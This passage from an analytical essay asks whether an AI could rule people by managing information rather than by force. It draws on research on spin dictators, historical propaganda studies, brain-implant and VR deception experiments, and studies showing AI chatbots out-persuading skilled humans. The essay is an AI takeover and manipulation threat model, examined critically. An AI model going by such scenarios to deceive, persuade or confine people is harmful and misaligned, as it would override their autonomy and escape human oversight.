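
Gitmez and Sonin (2023), in *The Dictator's Dilemma*, reached a similar conclusion with a fuller model, in which a leader chooses how harshly to punish opponents and how often the media will call him good when he is bad. More propaganda makes each favourable report less credible. But when punishment is harsher, citizens will support him even with a lower opinion of him, so he can rely on less credible reports and chooses more propaganda. Sending different messages to different citizens gives him no more power than a single public message. This is limited evidence against the idea that personalised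 persuasion must be stronger, because the citizens in the model differ in their initial beliefs and not in their weaknesses.

Honest information can also extend the reach of a threat. *Bayesian Persuasion and Information Design* (Kamenica, 2019) describes a model of speed traps by the economist Edward Lazear. Ten police officers can each watch one mile of a 100-mile road, the fine is $100, and speeding is worth $20 a mile to a driver. If the officers choose their places at random, the expected fine is only $10 a mile and drivers speed everywhere. If they always watch the same ten miles, drivers slow down only there. But if they announce that all ten will be somewhere within a particular 50-mile stretch, the expected fine there rises to $20 a mile, just enough to make drivers obey the limit. The announcement lets the officers control five times as much road as they would by watching the same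 ten miles, without deceiving anyone.

### What the model leaves out

The judge pays attention to everything and works out exactly what it means. Real people skim, forget and give up, so a ruler might succeed by flooding them with messages or boring them, which wouldn't work on her. She also has no emotions. A frightened judge might overestimate the chance of guilt, or convict on weaker evidence than she would accept when calm. Only experiments can measure how strongly AI can influence real people.

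The model also takes the judge's starting belief as given. Before the prosecutor said anything, she knew that 30% of defendants were guilty. A ruler who had supplied everything she had ever learned could have chosen that number too, so a limit based on it would protect her very little.

The judge's desires are fixed too. She always wants correct verdicts, and the prosecutor can only change which verdict she thinks is correct. The model therefore largely leaves out Lukes's third dimension of power, in which rulers shape what people want. A ruler who raised judges to enjoy convicting people could tell them the whole truth and still get 100% convictions.

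The model also leaves out physical force. The prosecutor always needs the judge's verdict. If guards could imprison defendants whatever she decided, her beliefs would make no difference.

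## Governments that rule by managing information

Most rulers can both use force and influence what people hear, so which of the two they rely on is a test of premise 4, the claim that illusion costs less, meets less resistance and lasts longer than force.

In October 1949, the novelist Aldous Huxley wrote to George Orwell about *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, Orwell's new novel in which a ruling party keeps power through surveillance, torture and rewritten records. According to Letters of Note, a site that republishes correspondence, Huxley thought his own *Brave New World* was the more plausible prediction. In that book, published 17 years earlier, a state conditions people from infancy and keeps them happy with a drug. In a passage that Gizmodo reprints, Huxley predicted that within a generation the world's rulers would find infant conditioning and drug-assisted hypnosis "more efficient, as instruments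 of government, than clubs and prisons". He thought rulers would not have to flog people into obedience if they could get them to love their servitude.

A generation later he looked wrong, because no government ruled by hypnosis and the prisons were full. *Informational Autocrats* (Guriev and Treisman, 2019) reports that 59% of the dictators who came to power in the 1970s and stayed there for at least five years had over 1,000 political prisoners in their worst year, but that later dictators behaved differently.

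### Fewer killings, friendlier speeches

The economist Sergei Guriev and the political scientist Daniel Treisman call the newer type of ruler an informational autocrat. He stays in power by convincing people that he is competent and means well, whereas older dictators frightened or indoctrinated them. Their examples include Lee Kuan Yew in Singapore, Hugo Chávez in Venezuela, Viktor Orbán in Hungary and Vladimir Putin in Russia. In a later book they renamed such rulers "spin dictators", in contrast to "fear dictators". Guriev says in Democracy Paradox's *Sergei Guriev Revisits Spin Dictators* (2023) that "spin dictator" means the same as "informational autocrat" and is easier to communicate.

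To measure the change, they listed every leader who first took power after 1945 and ruled a non-democracy for at least five years in a row. From more than 950 sources, including human rights reports, newspapers and truth commissions, they estimated how many non-violent people each government had killed for political reasons up to 2015. They counted deaths in custody and unarmed protesters shot by police, but not deaths in two-sided fighting. They divided each total by the leader's years in office and grouped leaders by the decade in which they took power.

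| Share of dictators with | Earlier group | Took power in the 2000s |
|---|---|---|
| More than 10 political killings a year | 62% (1980s) | 28% |
| More than 1,000 political prisoners in the worst year | 59% (1970s) | 16% |
| More than 100 political prisoners in the worst year | 88% (1970s) | 44% |
| Allegations of torturing dissidents | 96% (1980s) | 74% |

Human rights groups watch governments more closely than they used to, so better reporting can't explain the decline and may hide part of it. The end of many civil wars can't explain it either. When Guriev and Treisman left out leaders who had faced a civil war or major insurgency or had ruled for more than ten years, the share of remaining leaders with more than ten killings a year fell even more steeply, from 61% for the 1970s group to 17% for the 2000s group.

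Guriev and Treisman also counted words in leaders' speeches. Words related to violence, such as "blood" and "prison", made up 1.41% of the words used by seven overt dictators, but only 0.51% for five informational autocrats, close to the 0.65% for six democratic leaders. The informational autocrats talked about the economy more than twice as much as the overt dictators did. This is weaker evidence than the evidence on killings, because Guriev and Treisman picked the informational autocrats for their low levels of repression, and the overt dictators include Hitler and Stalin. The contrast therefore partly reflects how they chose the two groups.

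Friendly speeches don't show that anyone believes them. Guriev and Treisman looked for evidence of belief in the Gallup World Poll for 2006 to 2017, expecting educated people to see through a ruler more often than others. Where the press was free, people with and without a university education gave similar answers about how free it was. Where it was less free, educated people were less likely than others to call it free, by up to almost eight percentage points. They were also less likely than others to approve of an authoritarian government, but more likely to approve of the government in established democracies. Both gaps fit the theory, but eight points is a small difference if the educated see through the illusion and everyone else believes it. Pollsters in a dictatorship also face Scott's problem, since they can't tell whether people mean what they say or are just being careful.

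### Why rulers changed their methods

Guriev and Treisman explain the shift with a model in which a ruler is either competent or incompetent. A small informed elite can tell which, but everyone else has to judge by their living standards and by what they hear. If they conclude that he is incompetent, they overthrow him. An incompetent ruler can bribe or censor the elite to keep the public from finding out, but this spending lowers living standards, which is itself evidence that he is incompetent.

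In a poor country, repression often costs less than managing information. In a highly developed one, the elite is too large to silence, and only democracy can last. Between these extremes, an incompetent ruler may do best by managing information. If the model is right, premise 4 is true of only some societies.

They think the main cause is the spread of higher education, which gave more people the skills to organise opposition and made it harder to repress them all. They also think that trade and the human rights movement made visible violence more damaging to governments that use it. A country that depends on innovation loses a lot if it terrorises its most productive people.

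Violence can also ruin a ruler's reputation for competence. After troops shot the Philippine opposition leader Benigno Aquino in 1983, President Ferdinand Marcos could not deny complicity, and the movement that followed eventually split his army and brought him down. But Guriev and Treisman also cite a count of 46 crackdowns between 1989 and 2011 in which governments killed more than 25 people at unarmed protests. The killings set off wider protest in 30% of these cases and defections from the security forces in 17%, so most led to neither.

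### The force that remains

Some dictators of the 2000s, such as Bashar al-Assad of Syria, are old-style killers. Informational autocrats also use force, but more selectively, and they try to disguise it. Many prosecute their opponents for ordinary crimes, including corruption, adultery and illegal elk hunting. Others detain activists for a few days before a demonstration and then release them.

Lee, whom Guriev and Treisman regard as the pioneer of the method, once described how he dealt with students occupying their schools. He surrounded the buildings, cut off the water and electricity, and told the parents that dysentery was going to spread. The students gave up. Lee told this to China's premier after the Tiananmen Square massacre, as a lesson in how to avoid such a spectacle. His approach was still coercive, but it would have produced little dramatic television footage.

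He handled the press similarly, punishing journalists with lawsuits until newspapers censored themselves. A ruler like this coerces a few editors, owners and activists so that he can deceive many others. The deception depends on this coercion, though the public may not see any of it.

### When people stop believing

Russia is the most important case against the theory. Before the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, Treisman told the American Economic Association that Putin had become slightly more repressive but that the numbers of political prisoners and killings were still "quite low". In Meduza's *Putin's 'fear dictatorship'* (2023), he said it was now only reasonable to call Russia a fear dictatorship, though it still attempted some manipulation.

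Treisman and Guriev explain the change slightly differently. Treisman thinks Putin lost faith in his earlier techniques and turned from political advisers and liberal economists to the intelligence services, who knew how to intimidate people. Guriev, writing for Project Syndicate, puts more weight on the war. He says Putin expected a quick victory like the one in Crimea in 2014, and when he didn't get it, he replaced spin with fear, comprehensive censorship and crude repression. Data from the FREE Network, a group of economic research institutes, fit Treisman's account slightly better, because internet shutdowns in Russia began to rise sharply in 2021, the year before the invasion, and then accelerated.

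Guriev and Treisman had allowed for such reversals. Their 2019 article mentions Turkey, where the government detained tens of thousands of people after a coup attempt in 2016, and Guriev has since added Venezuela under Chávez's successor, Nicolás Maduro. Guriev maintained on the economics site VoxEU that most non-democratic governments were still spin dictatorships. This is a fair defence of a claim about averages, but it gives less support to premise 4, because he also ranked Putin among the most sophisticated spin dictators, and Putin chose force when the stakes rose.

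Orbán, by contrast, lost power in an election in April 2026, after 16 years in office. His party, Fidesz, lost to Péter Magyar's new party, Tisza, while Fidesz's media empire was still running. Tisza won 55.3% of the vote and Fidesz 36.7%, down from 54% in 2022, according to *Breaking the Spell* (2026), a brief from an advocacy network.

Fidesz used much the same methods in the 2022 and 2026 elections. In *Why were Russian disinformation, government propaganda and AI-generated campaigning ineffective in Hungarian elections 2026?* (Teczár, 2026), an interview, the social psychologist Péter Krekó said that in 2022 more than half of voters believed an opposition victory would send Hungarian men to the front. In 2026 Fidesz tried to frighten people about war and conscription again, but the message no longer worked. Krekó traces the change to a scandal that discredited the party, which had campaigned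 on morality. The president, an ally of Orbán's, had pardoned a man convicted of trying to cover up a paedophile crime. The media researcher Ágnes Urbán said in the same interview that she and her colleagues had paid too little attention to people who never believed the propaganda. She said that seeing it at work had pushed many of them, especially the young, into politics.

Other things also changed between the two elections. In *Orbán's Hungary Defeat Shows Disinformation is Not a Political Magic Trick*, Fülöp and Teczár (2026) warn that nobody can prove that disinformation, or its failure, decided an election, because voters also care about the economy, the candidates and the state of the hospitals. Whatever caused Orbán's defeat, his control of most of the media did not prevent it. A ruler who can no longer persuade people has to give up power, as Orbán did, or use more force, as Putin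 did.

### West German television in East Germany

Countries differ in many ways besides how their rulers handle the news, so comparing them provides only weak evidence about cause and effect. Two studies provide stronger evidence by using places where geography determined who could receive a broadcast.

Most East Germans could watch West German television, which was in their own language and covered their government critically. Distance and terrain largely cut off the Dresden district, in the southeast, from these broadcasts. *Opium for the Masses* (Kern and Hainmueller 2009) used this difference to test the common view that outside broadcasts undermine a dictatorship. The data came from a survey of 3,564 people in eight districts, mostly teenagers and young adults, which East Germany's youth research institute carried out between November 1988 and February 1989. Respondents put unmarked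 questionnaires into a sealed urn. In the Dresden district, 64% never watched West German television, compared with 2% in the other districts, where 65% watched it every day.

Comparing viewers of West German television with non-viewers, which shows almost no difference in support for the government, is misleading because people who disliked the government may have been keener to watch. Kern and Hainmueller instead compared people by where they lived, and adjusted for the few in Dresden who did watch and the few elsewhere who didn't. Dresden resembled the other districts in living conditions and in its 1946 vote, and East Germans moved house so rarely that few could have moved for the reception.

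West German television made East Germans more supportive of their communist government. It raised agreement with statements such as "I feel closely attached to East Germany" by about 0.2 to 0.25 points on a four-point scale. The most likely reason is that people watched it for fun. Viewers were more satisfied with what they could do in their free time, by 0.4 points on a five-point scale. They also felt slightly less attached to West Germany, perhaps because they had seen its crime and unemployment, but that difference could be due to chance.

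Emigration applications also suggest that West German television made East Germans more content. East Germans could lose their jobs for applying to leave, so an application was a strong sign of discontent. Within the Dresden district, counties with no West German television averaged 6.0 applications a year per 1,000 residents between 1985 and 1988, compared with 2.8 in counties that had at least some. When the authorities ordered the town of Weissenberg to take down an illegal satellite dish, its mayor and local party officials pleaded to keep it. They wrote that residents had become much more content and had withdrawn every application to leave. Other factors also mattered, since East Berlin had full reception but the second-highest application rate of the eight districts.

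The result supports Huxley more than Harari. The broadcasts made life more bearable without anyone having to believe anything false, and they helped a government that did not control them and had spent years trying to keep people from watching. In 1961 its youth squads tore down hundreds of aerials. Two economists later found a similar lack of interest in politics among students in Beijing. Few of those given free access to the uncensored internet used it to read foreign news.

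However, contentment did not keep the government in power for long. The Berlin Wall fell nine months after the survey ended, and until then armed guards had stopped people from leaving. West German television may not have done much to bring about the revolution either. In a later study, summarised in The Monkey Cage (2011), Kern compared similar counties with and without access to the broadcasts and found no evidence that they spread the protests of 1989.

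### Radio and the rise of the Nazis

The second study, *Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany* (Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues, 2015), compared German districts with stronger and weaker radio reception, more than 900 in all, allowing for differences in population, class, religion and earlier votes. It covers a period when control of the broadcasts changed hands. Radio carried almost no politics until 1929, when the government introduced news that favoured its own side and kept the Nazis off the air. Hitler took over the stations when he became chancellor on 30 January 1933.

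Radio hurt the Nazis while their opponents controlled it and helped the Nazis once they took it over. In September 1930 the Nazis won about 18% of the vote, and Adena and colleagues estimate that the party would have won about 22% without radio. In March 1933, after five weeks of Nazi broadcasts, it won 43.9%, compared with an estimated 41.0% without radio. That difference of about three percentage points is large for one medium in five weeks, but it is a small part of the total Nazi vote.

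During the same five weeks, the Nazis arrested Communist leaders and violently attacked Social Democratic meetings. Because this terror was national, comparing districts by their radio reception shows what propaganda added to violence, but not how effective propaganda would have been on its own.

Once the Nazis had consolidated their rule, election results no longer measured support, so Adena and colleagues instead used the number of Jews deported from each city before 1942, which depended largely on denunciations by other Germans, and the number of anti-Semitic letters printed in the Nazi newspaper *Der Stürmer*. Clearly better radio reception (one standard deviation above average) raised deportations by 21% and letters by 22%.

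These averages combine opposite effects in different cities. To estimate how anti-Semitic a city already was, Adena and colleagues checked whether its people had attacked their Jewish neighbours during the Black Death, in about 1349. In cities where they had, the effect of radio was roughly three times the average. In cities where a medieval Jewish community had escaped attack, the same improvement in reception *reduced* deportations by 28% and letters by 45%. Attacks six centuries earlier are an indirect measure of opinion in the 1930s, but radio also had a stronger effect in cities that had given more votes to a far-right party in 1924.

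The model of the prosecutor and the judge would predict the first half of this pattern, since the prosecutor has the most power over a judge who is already half inclined to convict. The backfire goes beyond what the model would predict. Adena and colleagues suggest that people who knew the broadcasts were false thought worse of the government for making them, and that some may have become more willing to hide Jews.

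### Less force, but not none

In all these cases information and force worked together. Singapore's newspapers faced lawsuits, East Germany had its wall, and the Nazis had their storm troopers. Managing information let some rulers kill and imprison far fewer people than their predecessors did, which supports part of premise 4. It reduces the force a ruler needs from day to day, but he still needs force in a crisis, when people may stop believing him. But Treisman says that repression, though it can work very well in the short run, leaves a government with economic trouble and the same domestic problems it started with.

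How much of this would apply to an AI depends on whether the cause lies in the people or in the ruler. The people would be the same, so they would still notice prices, wages and hospital queues, and some would turn against whoever they caught lying to them.

Other limits come from the technology. Radio sent the same message to every city, including those where it backfired, whereas an AI could tell each person only what that person was likely to accept. An informational autocrat has to bribe or frighten the journalists who know the truth, but if an AI wrote the news and answered people's questions, there might be few journalists left to silence.

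Human rulers also tend to believe their own propaganda. Social Europe's *Orbán's Propaganda Machine Lost Because Fidesz Believed Its Own Story* (2026) argues that Fidesz's control of the media kept its leaders from seeing why Tisza appealed to people. An AI that talked with millions of people every day could be much better informed, at least until they began to suspect its purpose. They would then have the same reason to deceive it that Scott's peasants had to bow.

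The rulers' reasons for giving up violence may not apply to an AI. According to Guriev and Treisman, the main reason is that educated people can organise opposition, which makes it hard to repress them all. That would matter less to an AI that could watch everyone and did not depend on human police. An AI that needed neither skilled workers nor foreign trade would also avoid much of the economic cost of terror.

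## What complete control of perception would require

Lee Kuan Yew and Viktor Orbán controlled much of what people read, but not what they saw for themselves. The machines in *The Matrix* control both. To copy them, an AI would have to send signals to every sense, detect the movements people are trying to make, and respond without a noticeable delay. It would have to keep the simulated world consistent from day to day and from person to person. It would also have to deal with people who remember a different life, and keep everyone's body alive and in place.

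### Sending signals to the senses

A headset controls what its wearer sees and hears, but the wearer still smells the room, feels the chair and knows which way is down. The machines in the film go further and send signals straight into the nervous system.

Surgeons have done this for sight, crudely, to help blind people. *Review of brain-computer interface technology in ophthalmology* (2026) describes a 57-year-old woman, blind for 16 years, who received a grid of 96 electrodes in her visual cortex, the part of the brain that processes sight. Current through 88 of them made her see spots of light. With training she could recognise some letters, including I, L and O, and point out where objects were. Surgeons removed the grid after six months. According to *Advances in neuroprostheses* (2026), a 60-electrode system called Orion let blind people locate fist-sized targets, but producing spots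 of light "remains far from reconstructing" natural vision. By comparison, each optic nerve has about a million fibres.

Neuralink, Elon Musk's brain-implant company, is developing Blindsight, an implant that would turn images from a camera in a pair of glasses into patterns of current in the visual cortex. In early December 2026 Musk wrote that the first implant would come soon. Neuralink had reported no human implantation up to November, according to Infobae's *Elon Musk confirma que “pronto” llegará el chip cerebral de Neuralink* (2026). Musk has compared what the first users will see to the blocky graphics of early Atari video games, but he expects later versions to surpass natural sight.

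These devices supply a missing sense. In a sighted person, the machines would also have to block signals from the eyes. They would have to do the same for touch, taste, smell, balance and the sense of where one's limbs are.

### Reading what people try to do

Engineers have made more progress in the other direction, from the brain to the computer. Neuralink's main implant records activity in the areas that control the hands and arms, and software turns it into cursor movements. According to the company's figures, summarised in Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* (2026), several paralysed participants have matched the rate of a person using a mouse, about 8 to 10 bits of information a second. In the same figures, participants have typed up to 40 words a minute by imagining moving ten fingers, each standing for a letter.

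On 25 November 2026 Neuralink announced that the US Food and Drug Administration had let it start a "pivotal" trial, a more advanced stage of testing, in people with the nerve disease ALS. More than 30 people had taken part in Neuralink's earlier work, according to Engadget's *Neuralink receives FDA approval for 'pivotal' brain implant trial in ALS patients* (2026).

Still, a cursor moves in only two dimensions, while a human body has more than 600 muscles. Someone who crosses a room while talking and scratching an ear uses many of them at once. The machines would have to read all of these intended movements. They would also have to stop the real body from moving, or captives who ran in the simulation would kick the walls of their pods. Stopping the body may be the easiest part, since the brain already paralyses most muscles during dreams.

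### Responding in time

To control perception completely, an AI would have to match sensory signals closely to people's actions. *AI-powered Augmented Reality as a Threat Vector for Human Manipulation* (Rosenberg, 2026) draws on experiments at the US Air Force Research Laboratory in the early 1990s, in which people handled virtual objects placed among real ones. A delay of as little as 70 milliseconds between sight, sound and touch could stop people from accepting an object as part of the room. Their sensations also had to follow predictably from their actions. For example, someone who puts a virtual book on a real desk will notice if the book sinks into the wood.

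Fine visual detail matters less than whether touch matches sight. Rosenberg gives the example of a dark room in which the furniture is barely visible. The room seems as real as a bright one until someone walks into a table and their leg passes straight through it.

People are much easier to fool when they don't control their own movements. The University of Glasgow's *VR can take users for a sneaky spin without making them sick* (2025) describes an experiment in which volunteers in headsets played a shooting game while a motorised chair turned them. The researchers could make the virtual turn four times as large as the real one before people noticed, so that a quarter turn felt like a full circle. Very few noticed even when the chair turned one way and the virtual world showed them turning the other. Concentrating on the game made them less likely to notice. Stephen Brewster, one of the researchers,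 said earlier studies had found that people were far more sensitive when they moved themselves. The captives in *The Matrix* walk wherever they like, so they would be harder to fool than passengers.

### Dennett's finger in the sand

The philosopher Daniel Dennett built an argument on the difference between receiving sensations and exploring. His book *Consciousness Explained* (1991) opens with evil scientists who remove a woman's brain while she sleeps, keep it alive in a vat, and try to convince her that she still has a body. (Dennett addresses the reader as the victim.)

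They begin with an easy illusion, feeding music into her auditory nerves, then adding warmth on her belly and the tingle of sand against her back. She concludes that she is lying on a beach, unable to move or see. So far a recording would be enough, because nothing she senses depends on what she does.

Then they let her wiggle one finger in the sand. What she should feel now depends on how she decides to move, and she can move in countless ways. The scientists could calculate the right sensation as she goes, but Dennett thought this would be too much for even the fastest computer. Or they could prepare every possible response in advance, but there would be too many to store, a problem called combinatorial explosion. Suppose she has ten distinguishable movements to choose from each second. The scientists need ten recordings to cover the first second, a hundred to cover the first two, and 10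 to the power of 60 to cover a minute, which is far more than the number of atoms in the Earth, about 10 to the power of 50.

Dennett saw using real objects as the one practical way to avoid so much computation. The builders of flight simulators put the trainee in a real cockpit and tilt it with hydraulic lifters, so they don't have to compute how every knob feels. Similarly, anyone can make a counterfeit coin and hand it to a sceptic. Simulating the coin would be much harder, because a sceptic who hefts, scratches, rings, tastes and looks at it takes in, within a second or two, more information than Dennett thought a Cray supercomputer could organise in a year. He granted that the whole deception was possible in principle, but only as a stainless-steel ladder to the moon is possible. He judged that creating the coin from nerve signals alone was beyond human technology and probably always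 would be.

### Computing only what people check

The obvious reply is that the explosion is a problem only for scientists who prepare every possible sensation in advance. The woman will move her finger in only one way, so a computer that works out each sensation as it is needed only has to handle that movement. It can also skip whatever nobody is sensing, such as the inside of a wall or the sand a metre down. Video games have worked like this for decades, drawing only what is in the player's view.

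Dennett thought video games supported him, because their makers had to restrict severely what players could do. AI has since weakened that point. Google DeepMind's Genie systems are world models, which generate an interactive scene from a description, image by image, as the user moves through it. Parker-Holder and Fruchter (2025) announced Genie 3, which ran at 24 images a second. Genie 4, which trusted testers received in October 2026, adds sound and characters who talk, and users can change the weather or add people by typing. Nobody had to script these possibilities beforehand. Computers can therefore generate sights and sounds in response to a user's actions in real time, at least for a few minutes. Genie 4 produces nothing to touch or taste, so Dennett's sceptic could still discover that a coin was an illusion by trying to pick it up.

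Record-keeping brings back part of the computational burden. If the woman draws a line in the sand and returns an hour later, she has to find either the line or signs of a tide. The computer therefore has to store what she and everyone else actually did, though not all the futures she might have chosen. That record never stops growing, but it grows steadily rather than explosively.

Genie 4 is weak at keeping track of the past. Google DeepMind warns that details can drift and objects can change, especially in longer sessions or when the user moves around, and that the system supports only a few minutes of continuous interaction. A scene stays consistent for up to two minutes, twice the limit of Genie 3, according to The Indian Express' *What is Genie 4, Google’s new world model*. Parker-Holder and Fruchter had already credited Genie 3 with "a few minutes", however, so the size of the improvement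 depends on how strictly one measures consistency. Google DeepMind also lists environments shared by several users and independent agents as an open research problem, whereas in the Matrix billions of people share one world for life.

Ordinary online games avoid drift by storing a single record of where everything is, from which each player's machine draws its own view. An AI could combine such a record with generated detail, but people can also compare facts that should be consistent with one another. The rings in an old tree should agree with archived rainfall figures, and two laboratories that test the same family's DNA should find the same relationships. To compute only what people check, the AI would have to anticipate which facts they will compare, perhaps years later, or else work out the consequences of everything it shows them.

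An AI that could read its captives' thoughts might anticipate a check, and one that could edit memories might erase the memory of a failed one. Either ability would answer the objection, but each is as far-fetched as the simulation itself. The reply defeats Dennett's claim that exploration *must* make the task unmanageably large. His weaker claim, that a fake becomes harder to maintain the more freely people can investigate it, still counts against the film.

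### The hijacked headsets

People may also need a less convincing illusion than philosophers assume. In *Inception Attacks*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2024) tested whether people in virtual reality would notice if somebody secretly put a copy of the headset's software between them and the original.

The researchers recruited 27 people aged 20 to 30 at the University of Chicago and told them the study was about their experience of virtual-reality apps. Nine used headsets daily or weekly, and eight had never used one. In the first half of the session, each participant tried an app or two for about ten minutes, returned to the headset's home screen, opened the web browser and filled in a form that asked for their university ID. In the second half they repeated these steps, but the home screen and browser were fakes that the researchers controlled. The session took about half an hour.

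All 27 participants entered their ID in the fake browser. Only one, who used headsets daily, voiced any suspicion before the researchers explained what they had done, and even this participant said the oddity would have been worth investigating only outside a study. After the explanation, 13 people could not recall anything unusual. The other 14 remembered small differences, such as a cursor of the wrong size, but all except the suspicious participant had taken them for ordinary glitches. Experienced users were more likely to notice differences but hardly ever became suspicious. Seven of the nine regular users recalled a difference, compared with two of the eight beginners, but one daily user said he would have assumed the company had updated its software.

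In a second experiment, 12 people met a researcher's avatar in a social app and answered four questions. For the last two questions, the team replaced the researcher's live voice with recordings. Ten people suspected nothing. The other two were among the four participants who talked to that researcher every day. One asked for a question to be explained and got silence, because the team had no recording for that, and the other found a response too generic. The first problem is like the one in Dennett's story, because the team had no prepared answer when someone did something unexpected. Yang and colleagues expected generative AI to fix this soon by imitating a particular person's voice in live conversation.

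The study's participants knew that they were in virtual reality. They were wrong only about which program was running, a much smaller mistake than taking a simulated world for the real one. The fake had to match a menu and a browser for a few minutes, and nobody had a reason to test it. People may also be more forgiving of oddities in a university study than at home. The participants had chosen to put the headset on, and could end the illusion by taking it off even if they had not seen through it. Half an hour was also too short to show how long they would have stayed fooled, or how they would have reacted when a simulated dinner left them hungry.

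People's readiness to explain the glitches away does carry over. They had learned to expect faults in headsets, so they learned nothing from seeing one. Someone who had spent their whole life in a simulation would find faults even harder to recognise, because they would have no other world to compare it with. If objects there occasionally changed colour overnight, people would look for a law of nature to explain it.

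### Glasses that add to the street

Augmented reality, which places virtual objects in the wearer's view of real surroundings, avoids much of the work that Dennett described. The real surroundings supply their own detail, as the cockpit does in a flight simulator, so the AI has to fake only a few things. Rosenberg thinks that Apple's Vision Pro and Meta's Quest 3 are the first consumer headsets to make virtual objects convincing in real settings, and that AI-driven glasses could replace the phone within about five years.

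Rosenberg imagines a sports fan who passes a stranger in the street wearing the shirt of the fan's favourite team, with an advertisement for a bar a few blocks ahead. The stranger does not exist, and other people on the street see different strangers. In another scenario, a simulated salesperson reads a customer's face and adjusts the pitch. He illustrates a restaurant version with a short film in which each member of a family sees a different waiter. He also warns that governments could use the same methods for propaganda. Rosenberg is forecasting what companies and states might do, and he does not report that anyone has done it.

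The forecasts are more plausible than the pods because they require much less, but they describe only partial control of perception. A hand would pass through the sports fan's stranger, and a friend without glasses would see nobody there. Rosenberg wants the law to make such checks unnecessary by requiring virtual products to glow or shimmer, so that nobody can mistake them for real ones. Wearers can always take the glasses off, though Rosenberg expects few will want to, because people without them will be at a disadvantage. Much of the influence he fears would come through conversation, which doesn't require glasses.

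### Memories and bodies

Complete control would also require hiding the switch from the real world to the simulation. An adult moved into a simulation overnight would expect to wake up to the same bedroom, the same half-finished work and the same people. The AI would need to copy all of these, and the Chicago experiment suggests that the people she talks to every day would be the hardest to copy. Otherwise it would have to change her memories, and none of the implants described above does anything like that.

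The machines in *The Matrix* mostly avoid the problem of prior memories by connecting their captives before they have known anything else. Only Cypher, who wants to return to the simulation, needs his memories erased. La Boétie's tyrants gain the same advantage with their second generation of subjects, who have never known freedom. An AI that planned to raise a generation inside a simulation would still have to take the children from their parents and control the parents by some other means.

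The AI would then have to connect people to the machines. Neuralink's surgeons place its device in the skull, and a robot threads flexible electrodes into the brain. The company has done this for a few dozen volunteers since January 2024. To do it to billions of people, an AI would need an enormous number of surgical robots and a way to force the surgery on the majority who would refuse. A headset wouldn't require surgery, but captives could take it off unless they were physically restrained.

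Simulated food has no calories, so for decades the machines would have to feed each body, remove its waste, keep it warm, treat its infections and turn it often enough to prevent bedsores. They would also have to protect the power supply and the computers, and stop anyone still outside from freeing their relatives. People in even one city beyond the machines' reach could cut the cables.

Someone who entered a pod willingly would still be confined if the machines would not let her out, even if she was too well entertained to try to leave. If she could leave whenever she wanted, the machines would be providing a service.

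Without volunteers, the AI has to overcome whoever defends people, take them from their homes and confine them before it can deceive them in this way. Complete control of perception may keep these prisoners quiet, but it isn't a way to rule by illusion instead of force, because the AI must first use force to capture them.

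## How far AI already shapes what people believe

Because the pods are out of reach, the argument has to rely on partial control. Premise 3 then depends on whether AI can change people's beliefs and whether people listen to it enough for that to matter. Experiments on tens of thousands of people show fairly clearly that AI can change beliefs. It is less clear how much people listen to AI outside experiments, and sceptics of mass persuasion think the argument fails on this point.

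### What a nine-minute conversation does

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, published by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues in *Science* in December 2025, reports the largest test so far of AI political persuasion. The researchers asked 42,357 UK adults to rate their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100. Most then exchanged messages with one of 19 language models, the kind of software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The researchers had instructed the model to argue for one side of one of 707 issues, from immigration to housing. After the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average, participants rated the statement again, and the researchers compared them with a control group that had no such conversation.

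A conversation with GPT-4o, a widely used OpenAI model, shifted people about 9 points towards the model's side, about one and a half times the 6.1-point shift from reading a 200-word argument by the same model. The ratio was about the same for the larger GPT-4.5. In 500 conversations chosen because the model, its training and its instructions should have made it most persuasive, people shifted by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.1 points if they had started out disagreeing.

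An average shift of 9 points is much smaller than a change of sides, since someone who moves from 30 to 39 still disagrees. Most people also have no firm opinion on most of the 707 issues.

People tend to have firm opinions about famous politicians. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues*, had more than 5,800 people in three countries talk to an AI that argued for one of the two leading candidates in a national election. Before the 2024 American election, about six minutes of conversation moved support by nearly four points on a 100-point scale, according to PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions*. In the 2025 Canadian and Polish elections, the shift was about ten points. Americans had probably heard most of what there was to say about Donald Trump and Kamala Harris, so the AI would have had less to add.

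Lin and colleagues describe their effects as larger than those of typical video adverts. But *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) compared a chatbot with adverts directly and found that, on three political issues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet shifted people's views no more than a campaign advert of 30 to 60 seconds. It is therefore unsettled whether AI persuades people more than ordinary campaigning does, and an advert takes much less of people's time.

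Lin's participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025), so the effect in a real campaign is uncertain. People who aren't expecting persuasion may be less guarded, but they can also leave the conversation.

### Why AI beats champion debaters

In these experiments, AI changed minds mostly by supplying a lot of facts, or things that looked like facts, rather than through the biases and addictions that Harari expects it to exploit. In the *Science* experiments, models told to give facts and evidence shifted opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Models told to appeal to the listener's moral values, or to draw out the listener's views before arguing, did worse than models given no particular strategy.

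Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point on average. The models had only a participant's starting opinion, the reasons for it and about nine other details, such as age and party. A chatbot could gather far more from someone who confides in it for years. Still, the result gives reason to doubt that personalization would be an AI's main advantage over radio.

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested AI against skilled human persuaders in text conversations. They recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, let them choose the issues, paid them for about eight hours of research each and offered a top prize of £1,000. They also hired canvassers from a fundraising firm, who had typically held about 10,000 persuasive conversations in their careers.

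| Persuader | Average shift in opinion, in points |
|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI held to human speed and message length | about 10 |
| AI without those limits | about 13 to 14 |

None of the 275 debaters and members of the public did better than the AI's average. Coaching let debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have said in their place, but any improvement was small enough to be due to chance.

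The AI's advantage was mostly speed. It wrote messages of 294 words in under a second, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to a debater's speed and message length, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of about 37, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. A ruler using AI to persuade people has no reason to impose those limits.

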